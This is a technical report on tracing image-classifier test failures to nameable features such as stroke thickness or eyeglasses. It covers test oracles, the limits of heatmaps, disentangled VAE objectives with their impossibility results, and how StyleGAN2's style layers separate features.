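# Tracing neural network test failures to semantic features through disentangled and style-based latent spaces

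## What it means to attribute a test failure to a feature

Attributing a neural network's test failure to a feature means claiming that a change in that feature of the input accounts for the failure. A semantic feature is a property of the input that a person can name, such as the thickness of a pen stroke, the direction of the light, or a beard. For example, "the network misreads sevens when the stroke is thick" attributes a failure to stroke thickness, while "the network misread this image" only reports one. An engineer can act on the attribution by collecting more images of thick sevens or advising users not to write with thick pens. Image generators are one way to find such attributions, because they can produce two images that, ideally, differ in a single feature.

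### Tests, oracles and generators

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing research, divides every test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and an oracle. In this report, the input is always an image and the system is a trained network. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. It tends to be the hard part. Even to test a small function that recognises leap years, the person checking the answer for 1900 has to know that it was not one. A formula gives that answer, but most images come with no such formula. When no automatic oracle is adequate, according to Barr and colleagues, the final source of oracle information is a human being.

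This section uses two systems under test as running examples. The first is a classifier that assigns handwritten digits to one of ten classes. Its inputs come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The features of interest are stroke thickness and slant, which both have numerical definitions, a rare property for image features. *Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2018) measures thickness by enlarging the digit (fourfold, for example), converting it to pure black and white, tracing the centre line of the stroke, and doubling the average distance from that line to the nearest edge. It defines slant as the angle of horizontal shear and computes it from how the ink spreads around the digit's centre. The same program measures both scanned and generated digits.

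The other example is a classifier that takes a picture of a face and outputs whether the person wears glasses. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), which introduced the test generator Detect, examined two such classifiers, a convolutional network with 99.70% test accuracy and a vision transformer with 99.17%. Adding glasses to a face changes the correct answer, so the output should change too. Reshaping the eyebrows or altering the sunlight doesn't change the correct answer, yet some edits of this kind lowered the classifier's confidence, and a few flipped its answer. A feature is spurious if it is irrelevant to the correct label but still changes the output, and Chen and colleagues require that change to exceed a set threshold. Their oracle therefore depends on which feature the tester has changed. Thickness and slant are also irrelevant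 to a digit's label, within limits. A stroke thick enough to fill in the loop of a 6 makes the digit ambiguous.

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The codes it accepts make up its latent space. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program draws the code at random from a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, and a decoding network trained on real images turns it into a picture that resembles them. The original version of the generator StyleGAN2 turns 512 numbers into an image 1024 pixels on a side. A latent direction is a line of movement through the latent space. A traversal is the series of images a tester gets by moving a code along one latent direction in small steps, keeping the rest of the code fixed, and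 generating an image at each step. In the convenient case, the series shows one digit whose stroke grows heavier from frame to frame, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

Generated images also bring back the oracle problem, because nobody has labelled them. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had people annotate every generated face in their tests. The annotators saw a man in at least one image where the generator was set to produce a woman. Throughout the study, the annotators' perception was used as the ground truth instead of the generator's settings.

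### What failing images and heatmaps leave open

Test accuracy doesn't reveal which feature caused a failure. Le Coz and colleagues point out that global statistics can rank competing systems but cannot identify the kind of input on which a given system performs badly. The convolutional network that Castro and colleagues trained reached 98.95% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, which leaves about 105 errors on a test set of 10,000. If one of those 105 images is a thick 7 that leans to the left and has a short crossbar, the network may have misread it because of any one of these features or a combination of two. The 105 images also include no thick sevens that the network read correctly, so a tester cannot tell from them whether thickness is more common among the failures than elsewhere.

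Automatic test generators produce more failures to explain, but many of them alter several features at once, for example by adding noise across the whole latent code or by changing lighting, texture and objects together. Chen and colleagues object that these tests reveal failures without showing which change caused them.

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how much it mattered to the output, so it shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced a method called StylEx for explaining classifiers with a generator, notes that heatmaps handle size and colour badly and can mark a region as important without indicating how it would have to change. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) reports the same weakness for colour, pattern and texture. This is a problem for the digit classifier, since thickness and slant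 occupy the same pixels. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example from faces, in which three heatmap methods highlighted the same patch of nose for a classifier of pointy noses and a classifier of big noses.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a network was trained on MNIST digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, yet most methods produced heatmaps of a zero that looked very much like those from a properly trained network. Some numerical comparisons distinguished the two even where the heatmaps looked alike. Heatmaps are still of some use. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies, lists an experiment in which they helped people detect spurious correlations under some conditions, though concept-based explanations helped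 more. Heatmaps narrow the search to a region, but the tester must still find out what about that region matters.

### Contrastive and statistical attribution

A contrastive attribution compares two inputs and states that changing only one feature between them flips the output. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier for which the probability of "cat" would fall by 10% if the pupils were larger. The other features must stay fixed so that the change in output can be attributed to this one. Swapping the cat for an arbitrary dog would also change the output, but the two pictures differ in nearly everything, so the swap would not show which feature was responsible.

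Let $G$ be the generator, $F$ the system under test, $s$ a code and $v$ a latent direction. The tester compares the images $x = G(s)$ and $x' = G(s + \delta v)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the step. To attribute a failure to the feature, the tester needs an oracle to judge $F(x)$ right and $F(x')$ wrong, and measurements showing that $x$ and $x'$ differ in the stated feature and little else. A single pair supports a claim about only one image, so to assert that thick strokes make the digit classifier fail, the tester has to repeat the step from many starting codes and report how often the output flips. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) did an early version of this for a smile classifier, moving generated faces along directions for heavy makeup or youth and recording how the smile score changed.

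A statistical attribution concerns a population: failures are more frequent at these values of the feature. *DeepHyperion* (2021) draws maps of this kind for digits. Each cell stands for a combination of feature values, its shade for the probability of misbehaviour, and one map indicates that thin, left-leaning digits are very likely to fail. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) gives thresholds instead: among images that a classifier labelled "syringe", the error rate rises to 35.19% when one numbered quantity, extracted from the image, falls below 0.2325. (A number is not yet a feature in the sense used here; someone still has to look at the images and name it.)

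A statistical claim requires different evidence. Every test input, including the successes, needs a value for the feature, and the failure rate in one range of values has to be compared with the rate elsewhere. Each range also needs enough inputs, a concern addressed by measures such as manifold combination coverage, which counts the combinations of latent values that a test set has reached. If the claim is to guide a repair, it also requires some assurance that the feature is not a proxy for another feature correlated with it.

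Statistical attributions go wrong on that last requirement, and Balakrishnan and colleagues provide the clearest example. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a set of portraits of parliamentarians from Scandinavia and Africa. Commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on its dark-skinned women than on any other group, and so did two research classifiers that Balakrishnan's team trained. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the benchmark have short hair, so the difference in errors between dark-skinned and light-skinned women could come from hair length rather than skin tone. To separate these features, the team generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, varying skin tone, hair length and gender independently, and fitted a regression to the errors of their two classifiers. Skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all had significant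 effects.

The two readings imply different fixes, either adding training pictures of dark-skinned women or adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone. The experiment covers only the two research classifiers, so it does not rule out skin tone as a cause of the commercial systems' errors. It also does not change the original error rates, which were higher for dark-skinned women in that benchmark, whatever the cause.

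A contrastive result does not show how often a failure will occur in use. A digit classifier might fail on every digit whose stroke is thicker than six pixels, but the failure hardly matters if nobody writes with such a pen. Its importance depends on the operational distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The *DeepHyperion* map does not provide this distribution either, because its probabilities describe digits that a search algorithm produced rather than digits that people write. An engineer repairing a system needs the contrastive claim most, but estimating risk requires the frequencies.

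### Four links between a latent direction and a real failure

When the evidence for an attribution comes from a generator, the claim rests on four links:

1. Control: moving the code along the latent direction changes the stated feature.
2. Isolation: the move changes little else.
3. Cause: the change in the output follows from the change in that feature.
4. Transfer: the same holds for real inputs.

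Control is the easiest to check. For digits, a tester can run the thickness program on every frame of a traversal, and *LeapFactual* (2025) still uses these measurements to evaluate altered digits. Faces have no such program, so *InterFaceGAN* (2020) re-scores each edited face with a network that predicts features such as age and glasses. This takes little effort, but the network's mistakes become errors in the check. Asking people takes more work. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected 555,000 human annotations to verify a benchmark of 10,200 synthetic faces.

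Edits meant to change one feature often change others too, which this report calls leakage. Castro and colleagues trained a generator on digits with exaggerated variation in thickness, and one number in its code came to control thickness. That number was also associated with height, because thicker digits tend to be taller, so a failure along that direction could be due to height. Leakage can be worse in the eyeglasses example. In one of the generators that *InterFaceGAN* examined, moving a face towards "glasses" raised its age score a lot, while moving it towards "old" barely affected the glasses. The generator had learned a correlation from its training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. If an edit adds both glasses and twenty years, a tester can't attribute a shift in the classifier's output to either one alone. A tester who has measured the leakage can sometimes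 correct for it by adjusting the direction so that it changes the unwanted feature less, or by controlling for that feature in the analysis.

Testers can correct only for features that somebody thought to measure, which makes the causal link harder to establish than the previous two. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered, after the annotators had finished, that their generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A gender classifier might well use earrings as a cue, but the regression did not include them. Faint generation artefacts create the same problem, since classifiers are known to react to changes that people barely notice. The researchers discarded faces that annotators rated as likely fakes or whose features were ambiguous, keeping 5,713 of 8,000 images. This filtering removes artefacts that people can see, but may leave subtler ones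 that affect the classifier. An attribution to a feature is therefore always relative to the alternatives that the tester has excluded, and it is more trustworthy when that list is longer.

Transfer from generated to real images has the least evidence behind it. Castro and colleagues tested whether generated digits match real ones in thickness, slant and the other measurements. They found no significant difference for two generators with 64-number codes, but a clear one for a generator with only two. A match shows that the generator covers the right range of handwriting, but not that the classifier reacts to a generated thick 7 as it would to a scanned one. Comparing errors tests this more directly. In the face study, the broad pattern was similar on real and generated pictures, with more errors on women than on men in both, but such agreement could hold even if a particular attribution failed.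 StylEx addresses transfer more directly by using a second network, an encoder, to find a code for a real photograph. The edit then starts from an actual input, though the generator still produces the edited picture. A tester can check stroke thickness without a generator by writing the same digit with a thicker pen, but few features can be changed so easily.

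## How a variational autoencoder is trained to separate features

Whether a tester can change one feature at a time depends on how the generator arranges its latent space. Researchers have repeatedly modified the variational autoencoder, or VAE, to improve this arrangement. A VAE has two networks that train together. The encoder turns an image into a code, and the decoder, which serves as the generator $G$, turns a code back into an image. A latent dimension is the direction along one coordinate axis of the latent space. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent dimension controls one feature and each feature depends on one dimension. With a perfectly disentangled VAE for handwritten digits, a tester could thicken a stroke by changing one number in the code, without changing the slant, height or any other feature.

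### Reconstruction and divergence

For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for every latent dimension $j$. The program draws the code $z$ at random from normal distributions with these means and variances, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that slightly noisy code. Write $q(z|x)$ for the encoder's distribution of codes for $x$, and $p(x|z)$ for the probability that the decoder assigns to $x$ given the code. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution from which a tester later draws new codes, usually a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, all dimensions independent). Training maximises

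$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x_i)}[\log p(x_i|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and most implementations compute it from the squared error or the cross-entropy between the pixels of the two images. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give its formula for a normal encoder:

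$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information about the image, because its values come from the same noise distribution every time. Encoding a particular digit with mean 1.5 and variance 0.04 adds a penalty of about 2.25, so it lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. In the experiments of Rolínek and colleagues, the dimensions split early in training into active ones, which have small variances, and passive ones, which are pure noise that the decoder ignores.

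The divergence term also makes the VAE usable as a generator. An ordinary autoencoder has only the reconstruction term, so nothing ensures that a code drawn at random decodes to a plausible image. But neither term is defined in terms of features such as thickness and slant, so any separation between them has to come from something else.

### What the disentangling variants change

The simplest variant, the $\beta$-VAE, multiplies the divergence by a number $\beta$ greater than 1. This improves disentanglement in many experiments but makes the reconstructions worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explained both effects by splitting the divergence into three parts. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole training set and $q(z_j)$ the distribution of dimension $j$ on its own. For any image and code,

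$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \log\frac{\prod_j q(z_j)}{p(z)},$$

because the extra numerators and denominators cancel. Averaging over images and codes, with a prior whose dimensions are independent, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big).$$

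The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a code contains about the image it came from, so penalizing it heavily hurts reconstruction. The middle term, the total correlation, measures the dependence among the dimensions and is zero only if they are all independent. The last term keeps the overall distribution of each dimension close to the standard normal.

Two variants put the extra weight only on the total correlation. Chen's team proposed the $\beta$-TCVAE, and Kim and Mnih (2018) proposed FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising*, which adds a separate penalty with weight $\gamma$. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out that the two objectives are identical when $\gamma = \beta - 1$.

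| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on dimension-wise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta$-VAE | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| $\beta$-TCVAE | 1 | $\beta$ | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | $1+\gamma$ | 1 |

Computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass over the whole training set at every step, so the methods estimate it, each in a different way. The $\beta$-TCVAE applies a weighted formula to each small batch of images, which gives a biased estimate but needs no additional network. FactorVAE shuffles each dimension of the codes separately across a batch, which removes any dependence between dimensions. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones. If $D(z)$ is its estimated probability that $z$ is an original code, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over original codes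 approximates the total correlation. Kim and Mnih found that this estimate was consistently too low, though the true value still fell during training.

They compared FactorVAE with the $\beta$-VAE on dSprites, which contains 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. At about the same reconstruction error, the best average disentanglement score was around 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for the $\beta$-VAE (1 is perfect; a later section explains these scores). The $\beta$-TCVAE also beat the $\beta$-VAE in tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, but only the better half of its runs scored relatively high, and the other half could still do poorly.

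How to treat the mutual information is less clear. Removing its penalty made no significant difference in Chen's experiments, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls its role controversial. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) instead control the quantity of information by penalising the distance between the divergence and a target $C$, which rises from zero during training. Their loss weights this penalty by $\beta$ and adds FactorVAE's penalty on total correlation, weighted by $\gamma$. When $C=0$, the loss reduces to that of the $\beta$-VAE if $\gamma=0$ and to that of FactorVAE if $\beta=1$.

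A low total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih give the example of a code in which every dimension except one has collapsed into noise. The dimensions are then independent, but the remaining dimension may mix several features.

### A traversal of dSprites

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) proposes a way to measure how thoroughly a test set covers the inputs. It includes an example of a successful result, from a VAE with six latent dimensions trained on the 4,096-pixel images of dSprites. The example is a grid with one row per dimension. The middle column repeats the starting image, an upright ellipse in the centre of the frame. Each row shows a traversal in which one number of that image's code decreases to the left and increases to the right.

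In the first five rows, the ellipse appears to change in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, in that order. Nothing changes in the sixth row. Its dimension has a divergence from a standard normal of 0.0014, roughly a thousand times smaller than the other five values, so the researchers call it a noise dimension and ignore it. A tester who copies this check should compute the divergence for each image and then average, which is how Lang and colleagues define an uninformative dimension. A dimension that tracks stroke thickness perfectly could still follow a standard normal across all digits, so checking the distribution over the whole data set isn't enough.

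The five matches are visual judgements of changes to one starting image, and the data set was built from exactly these five features. The match for shape is the most doubtful. When Kim and Mnih trained FactorVAE and the $\beta$-VAE on the same data, neither captured shape robustly, and both had trouble with orientation. Shape is difficult partly because dSprites has only three shapes, and a continuous dimension represents a three-way choice poorly. Dola and colleagues themselves note that no accurate method exists for counting or identifying the features in a learned latent space.

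### The same images from a rotated code

Even a VAE that reproduces its training images perfectly can mix its features, and a small example proves it. Suppose that thickness $t$ and slant $s$ are independent, that each follows a standard normal distribution in suitable units, and that a decoder $G(t,s)$ draws the digit. This code is perfectly disentangled. Now rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$z_1 = \frac{t+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt2}.$$

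Both new coordinates have mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}\,s-\mathrm{Var}\,t)=0$, and because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The rotated code therefore has exactly the same standard normal distribution as the original. To compensate, let the new decoder undo the rotation before it draws:

$$G'(z_1,z_2)=G\left(\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\,\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

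The decoder reconstructs each digit as before, and random codes still produce the same distribution of images. But one step along $z_1$ now changes thickness and slant by $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ each, and one step along $z_2$ makes the stroke 0.71 thinner and adds 0.71 to the slant. If the digit classifier fails along $z_1$, the tester cannot tell whether thickness or slant is responsible. Total correlation is zero for both codes, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

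Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem extends beyond the normal distribution. For any distribution with a density over two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ leave the distribution unchanged while mixing the variables completely, so that $\partial f_i/\partial u_j\neq0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$. One such map stretches each variable until it is standard normal, rotates the result, and reverses the stretching. A method given only images cannot distinguish a disentangled generator from its mixed counterpart, so it must fail on at least one of them. The theorem does not rule out success when the design of the model and the structure of the data happen to favour the right axes. Researchers call such built-in preferences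 inductive biases.

The same team then measured how often the existing methods succeed. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six kinds of VAE at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a bad setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of the seed.

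A tester could tolerate unlucky runs if they could be recognised without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the divergence, the full objective and an estimate of total correlation, and found no clear pattern linking these to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and using them on another. When the same score was used for both, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random pick in about 59% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different scores don't always agree about which models are disentangled.

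An image is usually encoded as the encoder's mean, without the random draw. As the penalties grew, the total correlation of the random draws fell, but that of the means generally rose. Only one of the methods, which penalises correlation between the means directly, avoided this. A tester who uses the means can therefore get correlated numbers even when the penalty has reduced correlation between the draws during training.

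### Why some axes are cheaper than others

Traversals like the one on dSprites suggest that VAEs find single features more often than they would by chance, which would not happen if rotated and unrotated codes were equally good for training. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which outputs one variance per dimension and no covariances, so its noise has to line up with the coordinate axes. Programmers chose this diagonal form for convenience, but it makes some rotations of the code better for training than others.

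Their example uses a decoder that turns two numbers into three pixels, $(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\,-3x+y,\,5x-y)$. The encoder adds independent noise with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, which produces an expected squared error of

$$(4^2+3^2+5^2)\,\sigma_x^2+(1^2+1^2+1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2+3\sigma_y^2.$$

With the means held fixed, the divergence term in effect fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. The error is lowest, at 24.5 in units of that product, when $x$ is encoded more precisely than $y$, because $x$ matters more to the image. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. Both dimensions now matter about equally, so there is little to gain from encoding one more precisely than the other, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4.

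However, training favors axes based on their effects on pixels, not on whether people can name them. In this example, rotating the code by about 5 degrees would lower the error further, to 23.2, because the effects of $x$ and $y$ on the image overlap slightly and the axes with the lowest error have no overlap. This resembles principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. If thickness and slant had equally large and non-overlapping effects on the pixels, every rotation would give the same error and training would not favor any of them.

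To test the explanation, the researchers let the encoder output a full set of covariances, which restores the symmetry. The average disentanglement score on dSprites dropped from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The diagonal form matters, although 0.33 is still a modest score on a scale from 0 to 1. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024, version dated April 2026) also discusses the diagonal form as the explanation that research gives for disentanglement in VAEs, which it says nobody knowingly designed.

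### Fixing the axes with paired images

A little information about the features can determine which code separates them when the images alone cannot. Locatello and colleagues suggest weak supervision, such as knowing which images belong together or using the order of frames in a video. Their theorem doesn't cover these cases, but the rotation example shows why pairs would help. Suppose the training set includes pairs of digits that differ only in thickness, and a training rule allows only one coordinate to differ within each pair. In the original code, a pair differs by $(\Delta,0)$. In a code rotated by an angle $\theta$, both coordinates differ unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Rotations by multiples of 90 degrees only swap the axes or reverse their direction. The rule therefore excludes the 45-degree code, and nobody has to measure the digits' thickness.

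For this to work, the tester has to make sure that the two images in a pair differ only in the chosen feature. If the thicker digit is always taller too, a dimension that changes both thickness and height will satisfy the rule. The pairs also have to cover the features of interest. With three features, pairs that differ only in thickness fix one axis but leave the other two free to rotate into each other. Pairs of digits are easy to make because image-processing software can thicken a pen stroke. For faces, someone would have to photograph the same person twice and change only the glasses.

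Full labels provide more information but cost more. Kim and Mnih object that people label inconsistently and leave out features that are hard for them to identify. Such omissions would matter for testing because an unlabeled feature may be the one that causes failures.

### Features that occur together

The penalties on total correlation assume that features vary independently, but in most collections of photographs they don't. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) distinguish between whether someone could change one feature without affecting another and whether the two are independent in the data. In their example of 3D-printed objects, colour and shape don't affect each other, but if the printers can make certain shapes only in some colours, the two will be correlated across pictures of the objects.

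When features are correlated, a penalty on total correlation can favor a code that mixes them over one that separates them. Suppose that thickness and height both follow standard normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 because thicker digits tend to be taller. A code that gives each feature its own dimension has a total correlation of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.5^2)\approx0.14$. Replacing the two features with their sum and difference, and rescaling, gives two independent standard normal dimensions that contain the same information, so the total correlation is zero. At $\beta=6$, the value that Chen's team used in its comparison of methods, the penalty adds about 0.86 more per image to the loss of the separated code than to that of the mixed code. The encoder's preference for particular axes might offset this difference or add to it. If the mixed code wins, one dimension makes digits thicker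 and taller together, and a failure along it leaves unclear which feature is responsible, as with the faces that gained both glasses and age.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested a mild case, using synthetic 3D faces that varied only in the two components of pose. They sampled the poses in four ways, from uniform and independent to correlated, with the most common pose at most four times as likely as the rarest. Under every sampling scheme, some $\beta$-TCVAE runs separated the two components, but this was less likely overall when the sampling was biased. Photographs usually involve more than two features, and the correlations between them can be much stronger.

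### Results on more realistic images

Even the successful dimensions can mix features when the model is trained on real faces. Chen, Li and colleagues trained the $\beta$-TCVAE on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and reported 15 features that it had found without labels. Some, such as skin colour and face width, have their own dimension. Others share one, and the researchers name them "Smile (shared with Shadow)" and "Glasses (shared with Mustache)". If glasses and moustaches lie at opposite ends of their dimension, a step towards glasses also takes the face away from a moustache, so a tester of the eyeglasses classifier would have to check for both.

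Newer designs have improved results on rendered scenes but have not solved the problem. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) introduced FactorQVAE, which restricts the code to a set of learned discrete values. On Isaac3D, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, some FactorVAE dimensions changed several features at once, while those of FactorQVAE were more stable and independent. On MPI3D, which shows objects held by a robot arm, both FactorQVAE and the $\beta$-VAE had clear difficulties.

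Disentanglement is harder to measure on photographs because most scores require the true value of every feature. Lang and colleagues propose an index that does not need these values, based on how strongly each output responds to each latent dimension, but they describe it as a non-causal surrogate. They also recommend training the VAE several times and aligning the results, because the order of the dimensions changes between runs. Thickness may be dimension 3 in one run and dimension 7 in the next, so a failure report that cites only a dimension number becomes useless once someone retrains the generator.

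Test generators can also use an autoencoder without requiring its dimensions to match features. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) tested classifiers on five data sets ranging from MNIST to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Its autoencoder also uses discrete codes, and its method moves the code of a starting image one step towards the code of an image from another class. A step from an 8 towards a 9 can change several features at once, so a change in the classifier's answer does not show which feature caused it.

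## How a style-based generator separates features

The VAE variants try to separate features by adding penalties to the training objective, whereas StyleGAN relies mainly on the architecture of its generator. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

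### From a random code to an image

Older GANs feed the code into the first layer only. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced that input with a fixed array of learned numbers, the same for every image, and used the code to adjust every layer instead. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, revised the design as StyleGAN2. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, StyleGAN2 generates an image in four steps:

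1. A program draws a random code $z$ of 512 numbers from a standard normal distribution. These codes make up the space $Z$.
2. The mapping network, which has eight layers, turns $z$ into a second code $w$, also of 512 numbers. These codes make up the space $W$.
3. For each layer of the generator, a learned affine map $s = Aw + b$ turns $w$ into a list of style values. Together, the style values of all layers make up StyleSpace, written $S$, and each single value is a style channel.
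4. The synthesis network builds the picture in 18 layers, starting from a grid of 4 by 4 cells and doubling the resolution every two layers. The style values control what each layer does.

*StyleSpace Analysis*, by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, counts 9,088 style channels at this resolution. Of these, 6,048 act on feature maps, the grids of numbers that layers pass to one another, and 3,040 act on the blocks that convert feature maps into colours.

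A style value works by scaling the weights of a convolution, the operation that computes each new feature map from small neighbourhoods of the old ones. Let $c_{ijk}$ be the weight that connects input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ in the neighbourhood. StyleGAN2 first multiplies it by the style value of the input map and then rescales the result:

$$c'_{ijk} = s_i\, c_{ijk}, \qquad c''_{ijk} = \frac{c'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (c'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

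The first formula is called modulation and the second demodulation; $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output map draws on two input maps with weights 3 and 4, and both style values are 1. After demodulation, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first style value changes them to about 0.83 and 0.55. Each style channel therefore changes the proportions in which a layer mixes its inputs, since raising the weight of one input lowers the weights of the others.

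The original StyleGAN normalised the feature maps, and most of its images contained small blobs resembling water droplets. Karras's team removed the blobs by moving the normalisation to the weights. They also stopped training at low resolution first, because it made teeth and eyes stick in place and then jump when they should have moved smoothly. Either fault could be a hidden cause of a test failure. When a tester varies head pose with the older generator, the system under test might react to the displaced teeth rather than the pose.

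Each layer also receives random noise, which determines details such as the placement of individual hairs and freckles. A tester should keep this noise fixed during a traversal so that only the code changes between consecutive images.

The mapping network exists because features in photographs are correlated. Karras and colleagues use the example of a training set with no long-haired men. Codes in $Z$ follow a normal distribution without gaps, so the generator has to bend its map from codes to images until no code produces the missing combination. As a result, hair length and gender no longer vary along straight, independent lines. Codes in $W$ need not follow a prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this bending. The researchers measured how much uncertainty about 40 facial features remained after a straight cut through the latent space. The score, where lower is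 better, was 9.88 without a mapping network and 3.79 with an eight-layer one.

### Coarse layers and fine layers

Early layers tend to control pose and shape because they work on coarse grids. One cell of the 4 by 4 grid covers 256 by 256 pixels of the finished image, so a change at that stage rearranges large parts of the face. By the time the grid has 64 by 64 cells, the layout already exists. Each convolution then combines only neighbouring cells, so it can change the colour of a cheek but not the direction the head faces.

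Two other parts of the design keep the layers' roles separate. Normalisation resets the scale of the feature maps at each layer, so a style value directly affects one convolution before the next layer's values replace it. During training, 90% of the generated images used two random codes, one for the layers before a randomly chosen point and another for the layers after it. This discouraged the network from relying on correlations between the styles of neighbouring layers.

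Karras and colleagues demonstrated this separation by copying some of the styles of one face into another. Styles from grids 4 to 8 cells across brought over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. Those from grids 16 to 32 cells across brought over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from 64 upwards brought over mainly the colour scheme and fine texture. *InterFaceGAN* reports a similar experiment that moved codes along a pose direction in all or only some of the layers. Changing all 18 layers raised the pose score by 0.51, changing only the first two raised it by 0.42, and changing only the last ten raised it by 0.00. Smiling depended on later layers than pose did. The first two layers raised the smile score by only 0.02, layers 3 and 4 by 0.32, and layers 5 and 6 by 0.24.

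The later layers affect lighting and skin colour, so a tester who suspects that either causes failures can begin there. But eyeglasses come from the same coarse layers as pose and face shape, so someone testing the eyeglasses classifier can't isolate them by choosing layers.

### Truncation

Generators produce their worst images from codes far from the centre of the distribution, where the training data offered few examples. Truncation pulls every code towards the average code $\bar w$:

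$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

At $\psi = 1$, nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$, every code produces the same average face. Karras's team used $\psi = 0.7$ for their sample images in the coarse layers only, which preserves variation in fine detail. Negative values of $\psi$ produce an "anti-face", in which viewpoint, glasses, age, colouring and hair length often flip together.

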